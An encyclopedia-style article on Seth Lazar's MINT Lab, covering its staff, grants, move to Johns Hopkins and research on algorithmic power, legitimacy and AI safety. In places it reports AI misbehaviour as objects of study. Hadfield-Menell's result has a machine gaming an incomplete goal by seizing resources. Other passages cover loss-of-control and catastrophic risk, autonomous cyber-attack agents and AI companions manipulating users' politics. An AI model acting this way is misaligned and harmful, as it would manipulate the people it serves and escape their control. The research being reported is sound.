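# The MINT Lab: Seth Lazar's research group on AI and political philosophy

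## The lab, its people, its funding and its move to Johns Hopkins

The Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory (MINT) Lab studies the moral and political questions that artificial intelligence raises. The philosopher Seth Lazar launched it at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra in April 2022 and still directs it. Lazar is now a professor at the Johns Hopkins University School of Government and Policy in Washington, DC. The lab has taken the Johns Hopkins name and is no longer only an ANU group, though older descriptions describe it as one. Most of its members are philosophers. They work with computer scientists and lawyers, and they publish at machine learning conferences as well as in philosophy journals.

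The lab takes its vocabulary mostly from political philosophy. A *normative* question is about what people ought to do or what would justify doing it, such as whether a platform had any right to close users' accounts. A descriptive question is about what is the case, such as how many accounts the platform closed last year. *Authority* is the right to exercise power over others, not just the ability to, so a mugger has power over his victim but no authority. Power has *legitimacy* when the people entitled to it use it by proper procedures, so a judge who passes sentence without hearing the defence has the authority to sentence but has not used it legitimately.

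A *language model* is a computer program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. A *language model agent* is a language model given tools, memory and instructions so that it can carry out tasks by itself, such as booking a flight or writing and running code. Philosophers already used the word "agent" for someone who acts for reasons, and some of the lab's later work depends on whether a machine could be an agent in that sense too.

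The lab began with a project to develop theories of power and its justification, and to apply them to the ways states and other bodies use AI to exercise power, according to Lazar's *Curriculum Vitae*. A social media feed illustrates the idea. An ethicist might ask whether the feed harms its users, say by making them anxious or misinforming them, and would want the company to fix whatever does the harm. Even if the company did so, a few executives and engineers would still decide what hundreds of millions of people see and whose words reach them. A political philosopher would want to know who gave them the right to decide that, and what rules bind them when they do.

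### From the ethics of war to AI

Lazar became known for his work on the ethics of war. He completed an Oxford doctorate on the subject in 2009 and published a book, *Sparing Civilians*, in 2016. He also wrote about risk, particularly how someone who takes moral duties seriously should act without knowing how things will turn out.

Lazar came to AI through a university project. In 2019 ANU put AUD 5.5 million into Humanising Machine Intelligence, a multidisciplinary programme on the morality, law and politics of data and AI, with Lazar as its founding lead. He stepped down to take up a Future Fellowship from the Australian Research Council, the national research funder. The fellowship started in April 2022, and the lab opened that month with a public lecture by Jamie Susskind, a British barrister who writes on technology and politics. The lecture's title, "Automatic Authorities: Charting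 a Course for Legitimate AI", also describes much of the lab's work in its first years.

Lazar has also held an honorary position as a distinguished research fellow of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI since 2021. Since 2024 he has been a nonresident scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. Its profile *Seth Lazar*, which predates the move, lists him in its programme on technology and international affairs. He gave Stanford's Tanner Lectures on AI in 2023 and advised the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in 2024 and 2025.

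### When the lab moved

Sources differ on the date of the move to Johns Hopkins. MINT Lab's news log dates it to January 2025, but Lazar calls himself "Incoming Professor" at Johns Hopkins from 2026 and gives 2020 to 2026 as the dates of his ANU chair. In late June 2026, the philosophy blog Leiter Reports wrote in *Lazar from ANU to Johns Hopkins School of Government and Policy* (2026) that he was still at ANU but had accepted the offer and would start in the autumn. By 27 October, Weinberg (2026), in *New*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, gave his affiliation as Johns Hopkins. The Johns Hopkins School of Government and Policy's page, *Seth Lazar*, gives no start date.

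Autumn 2026 is therefore the best-supported date for Lazar's arrival. The January 2025 entry could record his agreement to move rather than the move itself. It could also be a placeholder, since the log also dates all three of his 2024 appointments to January, which suggests that whoever entered them knew only the year. The lab was presenting itself as a Johns Hopkins group by March 2026, some months before Lazar took up his post there. It also keeps its ties to ANU. On the same website, it describes Lazar as a professor at both universities, and he chairs the supervisory panels of several ANU doctoral students.

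### The research programme, then and now

While the lab was at ANU, the Knight First Amendment Institute described its subject as "normative philosophy of computing" on its page about Seth Lazar, and PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, described it as the moral and political philosophy of AI in its entry on him. On its website at the time, the lab divided its research into four streams: AI and Power, Ethics for AI Agents, Moral Skill, and Sociotechnical AI Safety. The last stream covers AI's dangers as products of a technical system together with the people and institutions around it.

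By March 2026 the lab had replaced its streams with three projects and had a much more urgent mission statement. The lab now holds that the institutions that have preserved freedom and equality for 250 years are "in freefall" and in no state to absorb what AI will bring, and that its job is to help design institutions that will keep liberal democratic values alive. Unlike the older phrases, which name a field of study, the new statement commits the lab to a political aim. A reader who doubts that these institutions are in freefall, or who thinks liberal democracy is the wrong thing to preserve, will disagree with the lab before reaching any argument about AI.

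The first of the 2026 projects, Normative Competence, concerns the ability to recognise the reasons that bear on one's actions and to act on them. The lab regards this ability as a precondition for trusting any highly capable autonomous system. The project combines tests of AI models with philosophical work on what the ability consists in. Its precursor, Moral Skill, concerned the skill of users rather than machines. Under a 2019 grant of that name, Lazar and his colleagues set out to ask whether people who hand morally weighty decisions to machines become worse at making them, and whether better design could improve human judgement instead.

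Governing Agents succeeds Ethics for AI Agents and absorbs much of AI and Power. Its members ask what norms should apply to language model agents and to the people who deal with them, and what infrastructure a safe and decentralised economy of such agents would need. They want to prevent an era of *platform agents*, AI agents that dominant technology companies control and that users must go through. The project also covers the automation of office work.

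Post-AGI Political Philosophy has no obvious forerunner among the four streams. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system that can do the range of intellectual work people can do. The lab thinks AGI has already arrived under some definitions and that its remaining flaws will soon disappear. The project is about how people should live together in political communities once that has happened.

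The lab still works on Sociotechnical AI Safety, though the topic no longer has its own heading. It held a research retreat on the subject at ANU's coastal campus in May 2025, and one of its larger grants for this work is tied to the move to Washington.

### Members and affiliates

In March 2026 the team had 23 people, including visitors, and 16 of them listed philosophy among their disciplines. Daniel Kilov, who works in philosophy and cognitive science, manages the lab and is also a research fellow. Secil Yanik Guyot, the research engineer, has a background in cybernetics and data science. Both helped write the lab's work on evaluating the moral competence of language models, as did Caroline Hendy, a research assistant from linguistics. That work requires people who can build and run tests and people who can explain what moral competence is.

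The other two research fellows are philosophers. Jennifer Munt, who also works in political science, has lectured on what it would take for AI systems to respond to norms and be accountable. In October 2026, Weinberg listed Ned Howells-Whitaker as affiliated with both Johns Hopkins and the University of Pittsburgh.

All five doctoral students are philosophers, and four have a second field. Tim Dubber, who also studies political science, is the lead author of a paper with Lazar on the threat autonomous military cyber agents pose to critical infrastructure. Jake Stone has a background in law and wrote with Lazar about where demands of justice apply in systems that make predictions about people. Iman Ferestade comes from engineering and has published on when engineers should trust their computer simulations. The rest of the team are research assistants, a visiting computer scientist and nine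 visiting students, one of them from law.

Besides its core team, the lab has 34 affiliates, who hold posts elsewhere and write with its members when their interests overlap. One of them, Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, joined Lazar, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and others in a 2026 paper proposing that developers align AI with the agreements that people with different values would endorse. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, and Noam Kolt, a legal scholar, wrote with Lazar in favour of agents that answer to their users and not to platforms. Much of the work under the lab's name is joint work of this kind, so the size of the team is a poor guide to how many people produce it. The roster dates from before Lazar's likely arrival in Washington and may have changed since.

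### Grants and company money

Lazar lists the following external grants for his work on AI, with amounts in Australian dollars (AUD) or US dollars (USD).

| Year | Funder | Amount | Purpose and terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Templeton World Charity Foundation | USD 234,000 | Whether automation erodes people's moral skill |
| 2021 | Australian Research Council | AUD 1,020,698 | Future Fellowship on power and legitimate AI, from April 2022 |
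| 2022 | Australian Research Council | AUD 495,000 | Fair use of AI in insurance; listed with AUD 350,000 from Insurance Australia Group and AUD 100,000 from ANU |
| 2022 | Google | USD 10,000 | Unrestricted gift, for work on the social impact of language models |
| 2023 | AI2050 | USD 50,000 | Building up the normative philosophy of computing as a field |
| 2024 | Templeton World Charity Foundation | USD 999,886 | Three years on the social effects of language model agents |
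| 2024 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology | USD 500,000 | Two years on a toolkit for sociotechnical AI safety |
| 2024 | Survival and Flourishing | USD 480,000 | Unrestricted support for work on sociotechnical AI safety |
| 2024 | OpenAI | USD 50,000 | A "moral conscience" for language model agents |

In its first years, the lab was funded mainly by Australian public money. The 2024 grants total just over USD 2 million, and all are for work on AI agents or AI safety. Nearly all of the money comes from two philanthropic funders and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The Georgetown funding does not start until Lazar arrives at Johns Hopkins. In 2024 and 2025, Lazar also recommended AI safety grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is related to a body that supports the lab.

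Two of the funders, Google and OpenAI, build the kind of system whose power over people the lab studies. Their USD 60,000 makes up just under 3 per cent of the dollar grants that Lazar lists for 2022 to 2024. Google gave its share without restrictions, and OpenAI funded a specific project that Lazar leads with Kilov and the computer scientists Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Aaron Snoswell. Lazar also worked one day a week for six months in 2025 as a visiting faculty researcher at Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory.

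### Building a field

The lab puts part of its effort into building a community of philosophers who work on computing. Lazar, as quoted by Weinberg, says this is needed because the philosophy of AI has often been marginal in the discipline, and many who took it up had to work things out by themselves. His first step was the Philosophy, AI and Society consortium, which he directed from 2021 to 2023. It linked philosophers at ANU, Oxford, Stanford, Toronto, Princeton and Harvard, and held workshops at Harvard in 2022 and Stanford in 2023, as well as a two-day meeting for doctoral students at Oxford.

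The lab's later workshops included people from other professions. It held one with the Carnegie Endowment on democracy and AI in 2023 and another with Yale Law School on the philosophy of computing in 2024, and it ran meetings on sociotechnical AI safety at Stanford and in Rio de Janeiro. In February 2026 it helped to organise two workshops alongside a conference on safe and ethical AI, one on normative competence and the other on designing institutions that could cope with AGI. In the Philosophy of Computing newsletter, Lazar shares news and opportunities with philosophers working on normative questions about computing. The newsletter also publishes essays, including one in January 2026 by Lorenzo Manuali, a visiting student at the lab, about the constitution that the AI company Anthropic had published for its model Claude.

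The most ambitious of these ventures, *Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing*, began in October 2026. It is an annual volume with its own conference in Washington. Lazar is executive editor and Howells-Whitaker is assistant editor. According to Weinberg, Lazar thinks the conference is especially important now that an AI system can produce a superficially plausible philosophy paper in one attempt, because he believes progress in philosophy involves more than accumulating true claims.

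## Algorithmic power as a problem for political philosophy, 2019 to 2023

Lazar's early work on AI was about the power companies hold over people through search engines, social media feeds and online advertising. In 2021 he and Claire Benn, a philosopher in ANU's Humanising Machine Intelligence programme, published "What's Wrong with Automated Influence". *Automated influence* is their name for using AI to collect and analyse people's data and then target them with material meant to change their behaviour. Examples include an advertisement that follows someone from site to site and a video app's choice of the next clip.

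Benn and Lazar distinguish two kinds of objection to the practice. An *interactional* objection is that one party wrongs another, as when a company tricks a customer into handing over her medical records. A *structural* objection is about the combined effect of millions of dealings, including who ends up with power, knowledge and money. That effect can be bad even if each dealing looks harmless.

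### Privacy, exploitation and manipulation

Benn and Lazar question the usual complaint that companies take data belonging to the user. They doubt that a record of someone's browsing belongs to that person alone, since the website helped to produce it, and they see nothing inherently wrong with drawing conclusions from honestly obtained facts. Asking for consent doesn't help much. A company may need data from only a fifth of the population to train a predictive model, and it can then make guesses about everyone else from the little they cannot avoid revealing, such as what device they use. Once enough people have agreed to share their data, someone who refuses gains almost nothing, and the only real alternative is to stay off the internet.

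Benn and Lazar are more worried that the advertising business gives companies a reason to record everything. People then lose any space where nobody can observe them, and a few insiders can watch everyone else. Uber, for example, had a display called God View that showed the location of everyone using an Uber.

Benn and Lazar define exploitation as using a large advantage in power, knowledge or resources to get terms that the other side would refuse on a more equal footing. Trading free email for a user's data may not meet this definition, because one person's data is worth almost nothing. They compare users to millions of people who each own a piece of a priceless jigsaw, with many duplicates of every piece. A collector who buys a full set still has to assemble it at great expense, and it isn't obvious that he has cheated anyone. But users' combined data is enormously valuable, and the companies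 alone decide what to do with it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, executives at Apple and Google, rather than elected officials, decided how to weigh privacy against public health in using the data their companies held.

Benn and Lazar cite research suggesting that a targeted advertisement rarely changes any one person's behaviour, and that any change is usually minor. Yet a campaign with a tiny chance of swaying each voter can decide a close election if it reaches millions. Benn and Lazar call this *stochastic manipulation*. Even suspecting it is harmful, because people see little point in arguing with fellow citizens they think someone else controls. Benn and Lazar accept that recommendation systems have seriously harmed some individuals by steering them towards conspiracy theorists and other human manipulators.

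Their low estimate of the harm to most individuals may no longer hold, because it rests on studies of advertising from before chatbots could write a different message for every reader. A later paper, *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, also uses evidence about targeted advertising to reject the idea that users have little control over such influence.

Benn and Lazar give more weight to the structural objections, partly because the individual ones turn out to be weak and partly because of what a remedy would involve. A company that wrongs a user should stop, but when millions of small dealings have put too much power in too few hands, people have to decide together how to share it, and someone has to enforce the decision. Benn and Lazar are wary of giving that role to either companies or governments. Companies could curb misinformation only by taking even more control over what people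 see, and governments are already so powerful that they would be more dangerous still with the same data. The consent of individual users cannot justify power over whole populations, whoever holds it. Benn and Lazar call this a crisis of legitimacy, and they end without a solution.

### The Algorithmic City

Lazar gave his Tanner Lectures on 26 and 27 January 2023, according to MINT Lab's *Tanner Lectures*. *Lecture I* (Lazar 2024), a written version of the first, begins with the American philosopher John Dewey. In the 1920s Dewey argued that steam and electricity had changed how people live together more than anything before them, and that political philosophy had to change too. Lazar thinks computing has changed how people live together just as much, and that most political philosophers have carried on as if it hadn't.

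Lazar calls the systems through which people now deal with one another *algorithmic intermediaries*. They include social media, search engines, online marketplaces, messaging apps, chatbots and the software that managers use to monitor warehouse workers. All of these systems shape the interactions they carry. A program that helps a judge decide on bail is not an intermediary, because the judge and the defendant don't communicate through it. Lazar calls the whole network of relationships that run through intermediaries the *Algorithmic City*. It includes friendships, jobs and markets that also exist offline.

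Whoever runs an intermediary has power over the people who use it. A company can bury a shop's listing in its search results or close someone's account. Its design choices also affect how much power users have over one another, for instance how easily a crowd can harass one person. Over the years those choices change whole areas of life, as they have changed dating and the news. Lazar calls systems used to exercise power in this way "automatic authorities", which is also the title of a 2024 paper on power and AI.

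Lazar contrasts two ways of exercising power. *Extrinsic power* sets limits from outside, such as a speed limit, and leaves people to deal with one another within them, as a river's banks contain the water. *Intermediary power* comes from constituting the relationship itself, and he compares it to the bonds between the water's molecules. For example, two people who know each other only through a dating app can interact only in the ways its designers allow, so they can't exchange photographs unless the app has a feature for it.

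Go-betweens have always had some power of this kind. Iago, in *Othello*, destroys a marriage by controlling what a husband believes about his wife, but he can manipulate only a few people at a time. A language shapes what millions of people can say to one another, but nobody can change it at will. The owner of a large platform can deliberately change how millions of people communicate. Lazar's example is Mark Zuckerberg's decision to alter Facebook's News Feed so that politically divisive material would spread less. Because someone made that decision, critics know whom to hold responsible, which is much harder with a language or an economic system.

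Intermediary power makes *pre-emptive governance* possible, which means controlling behaviour by deciding which options exist, without threatening penalties. When users groped other people's avatars in Meta's virtual world, the company could have banned the offenders, but instead it gave each avatar a boundary that others could not cross. Designers can also add options they want people to take, or steer each person with prompts that adapt to their past behaviour, which the legal scholar Karen Yeung calls hypernudging.

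### What, how and who

Lazar doesn't want to abolish this power, because people get too much from these systems to give them up and someone has to protect users from one another. He also thinks that better designers could use the systems to make society freer and more equal. But he is always suspicious of power, because it threatens three things he values: freedom from wrongful interference, relationships between equals, and people's ability to shape the terms of their life together. So good results are not enough to justify it. He also asks what the power is for, how its holders use it, and who has the right to it.

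Suppose a social media company removes the share button from posts that accuse a named person of a crime. Users lose the option to share these posts, but the company punishes nobody.

The "what" question is about the company's purpose. Protecting people from false accusations is a good aim, but the change will also stop some true warnings, so the company has to show that the aim justifies blocking them. The "how" question is about whether the company announced the rule, whether the rule also covers celebrities and police departments, and whether a user can appeal when the software misreads a post. The change could pass on both counts and still fail on "who". Lazar holds that the right to govern a community has to come from that community, through democratic procedures, and the company made this change without asking anyone. He makes the same complaint about Facebook's Oversight Board, which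 reviews the company's decisions to remove posts. The board's rulings often seem reasonable and its procedures careful, but its authority comes only from Facebook's decision to set it up.

The same questions apply to chatbots. AI companies talk about "aligning" their models with human values, and Lazar points out that alignment governs the user as well as the model. When Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to explain how to build a bomb, it takes an option away from whoever is asking. In the training method he describes, one copy of the model writes pairs of answers, another copy ranks them against a written set of principles, and the company uses the rankings to train the model further. The principles in Claude's first "constitution" overlapped and conflicted, and none took priority, so the model did much of the interpreting. Lazar concludes that the model, as well as the company, exercises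 power over users. Even perfect alignment of this kind would answer only the "what" question.

### Trouble for existing theories

Political philosophers have long had theories about all three questions, but they developed them mainly for states that govern through law. Lazar argues that each theory faces difficulties when applied to governing through design.

Philosophers writing about authority mostly ask what gives a state the right to force people to obey. Lazar imagines Pre-Emptopolis, an online world where people spend most of their lives and whose designers have removed every option they disapprove of. Nobody steals, because the software offers no way to take another person's property. The designers never threaten anyone, and obedience isn't at issue because nobody can disobey. If authority were only about coercion, it would make no sense to ask whether the designers had any right to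 rule, but it clearly does. Lazar concludes that philosophers should ask what gives some people the right to govern others, whether by force or by design. His argument doesn't depend on real platforms being like Pre-Emptopolis. He grants that they still rely heavily on penalties and that no software is perfectly secure.

*Procedural legitimacy* is harder to secure for algorithmic power than for law, because law has what Lazar calls accidental virtues, benefits that follow from how it works. A law works only if most people follow it voluntarily, so a government has to tell them what it is. People can also break a law in public to win others to their cause. A designer can remove an option without telling users or needing their cooperation. The users in the earlier example may never learn that the company removed their share button, and they can't protest by using it anyway. Anyone who wants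 such a system to be open and leave room for resistance has to design it that way.

Lazar also relies on publicity in "Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation", which argues that the powerful owe the public an account of how their systems make decisions, because people cannot hold their rulers to the rules unless they can find out what the rules are and whether the rulers follow them. The philosophers Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue against an individual right to an explanation, but the powerful can have a duty to the public even if individuals have no such right. A company could publish enough for citizens to judge how its system treats people in general without telling each user why it hid a particular post. The two positions would conflict only if the public needed those individual explanations to judge the system.

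The last difficulty is *justificatory neutrality*, the liberal ideal that governments should justify what they do by reasons people can share even if they disagree about how to live. A legislature can get close to this by banning the worst conduct and taking no position on the rest, but the designers of a social media feed have to put some posts above others. Lazar adds that they are partly responsible for what users do with the options they provide, and that platforms whose owners take a hands-off approach reliably turn toxic. He thinks designers should give up strict neutrality if they must, but still make room for many ways of life.

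Lazar argues that users' freedom to leave a platform doesn't justify its power over them, because a choice between bad rulers gives none of them a right to rule, and one person's departure does nothing about the platform's effects on everyone else. He supports regulation by democratic governments, but notes that it can't give a company authority over users in other countries, whom the regulating parliament doesn't represent. He argues that even users who can vote for that parliament should also have a say within any system that takes up much of their lives, much as the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that a boss's power over workers needs more than the approval of employment law. This argument will not convince anyone who thinks elections already give people enough say over private companies.

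### Communicative justice

Lazar applied the theory to online speech in his second lecture, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published as *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*. He released another version as *Lecture II* (2024). He argues that freedom of expression gives platform companies too little guidance. That principle covers when to leave speakers alone, but a company that ranks posts is always intervening, and two rankings can leave everyone equally free to speak while giving them very different audiences. Since almost anyone can post, attention is the scarce resource, and how to divide it among equals is a question of justice.

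A theory of *communicative justice* therefore needs an account of what communication is good for. For Lazar, its benefits include being listened to, learning things, cooperating, finding a community and having fun. He adds a good that people can only have together, which he calls *civic robustness*. A society has it when people affected by someone's power can find one another, form a public and hold the powerful to account. This can happen outside democratic institutions, for example when students organise against a university's management.

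Lazar draws on the American philosopher John Rawls to explain how attention should be distributed. He argues that speakers should have a fair chance to reach an audience, much as Rawls thought people should have a fair chance at jobs. Companies should also make sure that disadvantaged groups in the audience are not served worse because of their position in society. Lazar is also concerned with how burdens are shared. If a company leaves users to block their own abusers, it gives victims the work of policing abuse.

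Some of the worst harms online come from many small acts. Lazar imagines a man trapped in a tank who drowns once it holds 700 litres, and a thousand people who each pour in a litre of water. In the same way, thousands of people can each "like" a cruel remark about someone, and no single like is serious enough to justify a ban. Lazar proposes that the social media company show such posts to fewer people, because its system combined the likes into something harmful.

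This is more useful to a designer than a general appeal to free speech, but it leaves the hardest decisions open. A company still has to decide which posts are deceptive and which are merely wrong, and people will disagree along political lines. Lazar admits that no set of principles can settle this neutrally, and says that such decisions therefore need democratic authorisation. He doesn't think users give that authorisation by signing up, or that an AI would have the right to run public debate just because it did so perfectly.

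### Jørgensen's objections

The philosopher Renée Jørgensen, one of four commentators on the lectures, agrees in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City* (2023) that designing a platform is a way of governing people, and that theories about state coercion cannot deal with it. She thinks Lazar makes the problem look newer than it is because he starts with the people who hold power. She would start with the people subject to it and ask what options they need in order not to be oppressed. On her approach, any restriction needs a justification, even if nobody in particular imposes it. Such restrictions are easy to miss if one is looking for a ruler who lacks the right to rule.

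Feminist philosophers and philosophers of race have worked this way for decades. Susan Okin criticised Rawls for neglecting how family life and the division of housework kept women subordinate. Iris Marion Young studied how institutions and everyday relationships limit what some groups can do, and Charles Mills studied how law decides who counts as a person. In Jørgensen's view, Lazar finds little to build on because he looks mainly at philosophers who put the state's authority first.

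Her most damaging objection is that law also governs by leaving options out. Under coverture, a married woman in the United States could not keep property in her own name. No law had to forbid it, because the law treated her as an extension of her husband. Women there could not get credit in their own names until 1974. In Italy in 2023, the government recognised only the biological parent in a same-sex couple, and the city of Padua removed mothers who had not given birth from their children's birth certificates. A mother removed in this way cannot defy the rule by acting as a legal parent, just as a user cannot press a button that does not exist.

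Jørgensen argues that the kind of option matters, regardless of whether rulers use law or software. Some options, such as being married or calling another user through an app, exist only because an institution creates them, and whoever runs the institution can remove them. Others, such as speaking or writing, are general-purpose, and people find ways around restrictions on them online and offline. When Chinese protesters held up blank sheets of paper in 2022, others got past online censors by repeatedly posting the words "good" and "yes". Openness and room for resistance are therefore not inherent virtues of law. A government has to provide them only when it needs people's cooperation.

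She also rejects the idea that designers endorse whatever they make possible. A company that lets people post text doesn't endorse every sentence they write. She thinks that if neutrality is a sham online, it is also a sham offline, because a city has to choose a shape for its benches and no shape suits everybody. She does accept that automated censors leave less room for a sympathetic official to look the other way, and that states can now link traces of a person across huge datasets.

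Lazar answers some of this in his 2024 text, though he doesn't present the passages as replies to her. He concedes that law differs only in degree, because it creates some options too, but insists that most of what people do offline doesn't depend on it. He also says he knows of no theory of authority that addresses what gives a state the right to create those options. His question about authority therefore remains open, even if others described the power before he did. On endorsement, he holds that once designers know how people use a feature and could switch it off, leaving it on is a deliberate choice. That makes them partly responsible for the result, but it doesn't mean they endorse it, just as a phone company doesn't approve of the lies it knows some customers tell each other on the phone.

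The journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published the first lecture on 27 January 2025 as Lazar's *Governing the Algorithmic City*. Oxford University Press is due to publish his full response to Jørgensen in a book, together with her comments and those of the philosopher Joshua Cohen, the sociologist Marion Fourcade and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. In 2024 Lazar was calling the book *Connected by Code*. It is now titled *The Algorithmic City*, and its announced publication date has moved from 2026 to February 2027.

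## AI safety, democracy and the governance of AI agents, 2023 to 2025

By 2023 companies and governments were spending heavily on AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing harm. The simplest definition of the field includes any project that aims to reduce harm from AI, but *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) points out that safety researchers often describe their goal in terms of catastrophes that future systems might cause. Which definition people use affects whose problems get attention and money.

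In 2023 Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, published the editorial *AI safety on whose terms?* in *Science*. The British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on AI models. Large AI companies said they were investing in safety research, while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from their existing products. Lazar and Nelson argued that technical research alone could not answer the most important questions. According to Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), these include what accountability the public needs from AI companies and how to govern a technology that might transform society. Lazar and Nelson called for sociotechnical research, which also covers the people and institutions around a system.

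A hospital might use a language model to draft instructions for patients going home. A technical team can measure how often the drafts contain mistakes and train the model to make fewer. A sociotechnical team would also find out who is responsible if a patient takes the wrong dose, and whether nurses on a busy ward have time to check the drafts, since even a model that rarely makes mistakes could be dangerous if nobody does.

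### The Stanford workshop

On 16 and 17 November 2023, the lab and two Stanford centres held a workshop for AI safety researchers and people who study fairness and accountability in existing systems. Valenzuela and Harding (2024) describe the talks and the arguments that followed in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*. Shazeda Ahmed of UCLA portrayed the safety researchers as a close-knit community with its own forums, career advice and prize competitions. These ties had helped the field grow quickly, but a community whose members thought so alike could easily shut other people out.

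The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued that AI safety researchers have a mathematical reason to involve more people in their work. He and Simon Zhuang had studied cases where someone cares about several independent things but gives a machine a goal that covers only some of them. The machine can raise its score by taking resources from whatever the goal leaves out. Under mild assumptions, the outcome eventually becomes arbitrarily bad for the person who set the goal. Hadfield-Menell then applied the same proof to a group in which each member cares about something different. Anyone whose concern the goal omits misses the benefits and ends up worse off than before. For example, a navigation app that counted only drivers' travel time would send more and more traffic down quiet streets, making things worse for residents. Some in the audience replied that people's concerns are often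 connected in real systems, in which case the conclusion may not follow.

Speakers from two AI companies described attempts to consult the public. Deep Ganguli of Anthropic presented a project in which a representative sample of 1,000 Americans voted on rules for a model and proposed new ones. Researchers trained one model on the public's rules and another on the company's. The models performed equally well, but the one trained on the public's rules showed slightly less bias on a standard test. At Google DeepMind, Nahema Marchal, Iason Gabriel and their colleagues used focus groups from marginalised communities to write rules, which also differed from the developers' own.

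Audience members asked whether a company could make its rules legitimate by running the consultation itself, a doubt similar to Lazar's about the authority of Facebook's Oversight Board. They also worried that keeping only widely supported rules would favour majorities. Since the public's rules made little difference to the measured results, the better argument for consulting people is that they have a right to a say.

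### Extinction and other dangers

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. It called for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) disagreed, because they thought people using AI recklessly or maliciously could cause a disaster long before an AI could do so by itself. They also believed that most signatories expected runaway AI to require a scientific advance nobody could foresee, but that existing systems were already doing harm that governments could reduce. They were wary of letting industry leaders both profit from a dangerous technology and shape the rules for it. They supported precautions against extreme risks, but asked whether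 a democratic majority wanted anyone to build systems that might pose them.

*Yes, avoiding extinction from AI is an urgent priority*, a response on the safety research website AI Alignment Forum, argued the opposite. The case for that view is strong. A society can recover from inequality or an abusive monopoly, but not from extinction. Even a distant danger is urgent if the solution will take decades to find. Lazar and his co-authors said that industry leaders who feared their next systems should shut down their data centres. However, a company that did so alone would leave development to less careful rivals.

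Better institutions also cannot replace the technical work. A regulator could order companies to build only systems that people can control, but that would achieve little if no engineer knew how to build one. According to IVADO's announcement of his lecture, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio traces the risk of losing control to the way companies already train AI. If he is right, the danger doesn't depend on an unforeseeable breakthrough, which removes one of the 2023 essay's main reasons for putting other risks first.

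Lazar made this distinction central to a lecture he gave at ANU, at Purdue University and, in April 2024, at the University of Hong Kong. The abstract of *What, if Anything, Should We Do, Now, About Catastrophic AI Risk?* separates the risks of existing systems and their gradual improvements from those that depend on a major scientific breakthrough. Lazar says he puts the risks of existing systems first because people have to understand a technology before they can make it safer at a reasonable cost, not because more is at stake. For the risks that depend on a breakthrough, he recommends building institutions and research communities that can adapt as knowledge grows. An obvious worry is that people may be unable to study a dangerous system until it already exists.

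The ANU lecture was part of a colloquium the lab held in March 2024. The programme, MINT Lab's *Workshop on Catastrophic AI Risk*, shows that the other speakers disagreed about the danger. David Thorstad argued that philosophers had not justified the growth assumptions behind the idea that self-improving AI would quickly far surpass people. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini thought there was still cause for serious concern, despite recent criticism of the main argument for catastrophe. Kirk-Giannini later co-wrote *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025), which found a good deal of overlap in what the two camps wanted from AI.

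In *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024), Lazar accepted that the next generation of models might make one catastrophic danger possible: agents that attack computer systems by themselves and do more damage than any earlier attacker. Dubber, Lazar and their colleagues wrote about military agents of this kind in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025). Lazar's priorities had changed little since 2023, but they now gave him a reason to work on a catastrophic risk, because this one could come from improvements to existing systems.

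### Agents and the state of democracy

On 2 August 2024 the Knight First Amendment Institute announced that Seth Lazar would be its senior AI advisor for the 2024–25 academic year (*Seth Lazar Joins Knight Institute as Senior AI Advisor*, 2024). He was to bring together researchers, companies, campaigners and policymakers to work on the risks that advanced AI poses to democracy. The institute planned a private workshop for autumn 2024, where authors would criticise one another's drafts. A public symposium, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Freedoms* (2025), followed at Columbia University on 10 and 11 April 2025 and included a panel on the conflict between AI safety and free expression.

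Lazar and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar wrote the essay *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* (2025) for the institute. They assume that companies will soon have agents that can do a wide range of computer work as well as a competent person, though people will still have to direct them. They look for features of these agents that would make particular harms or benefits more likely, given the current state of democracies, but don't try to predict the overall effect. By their figures, just over a quarter of the world's people lived in a democracy in 2024, down from about half in 2016.

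Agents could worsen several existing problems. If they replace many office workers, those who lose their livelihoods may turn to leaders who promise to overturn the existing order. Lazar and Cuéllar think this happened in parts of the American Midwest after factories moved to China.

Money would also flow from workers to AI companies. Americans earn over $12.5 trillion a year in wages and salaries, while Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Meta together took in about $2.06 trillion in 2024. Lazar and Cuéllar think agents could easily double or triple that revenue. If the increase came only from American pay, it would take between a sixth and a third of it, so the comparison is more useful for showing the stakes than as a forecast. Lazar has also worked on the AI Power Disparity Index, a proposed compound measure of how much power different actors have to shape AI.

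Other dangers would be largely new. Advertising changes few minds, but people listen to friends, and an AI companion could spend months winning someone's trust at almost no cost. Whoever controlled the companion could then use that trust to change the person's politics. Lazar and Cuéllar admit that nobody knows how well this would work, though there is early evidence that people become very attached to their companions.

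AI agents could also remove a check on political leaders. A president who gives an unlawful order needs many officials to carry it out, and some may refuse, but software that simply follows instructions would obey. Its designers could try to give it something like a conscience, but it is unclear whether anyone could trust its moral judgement.

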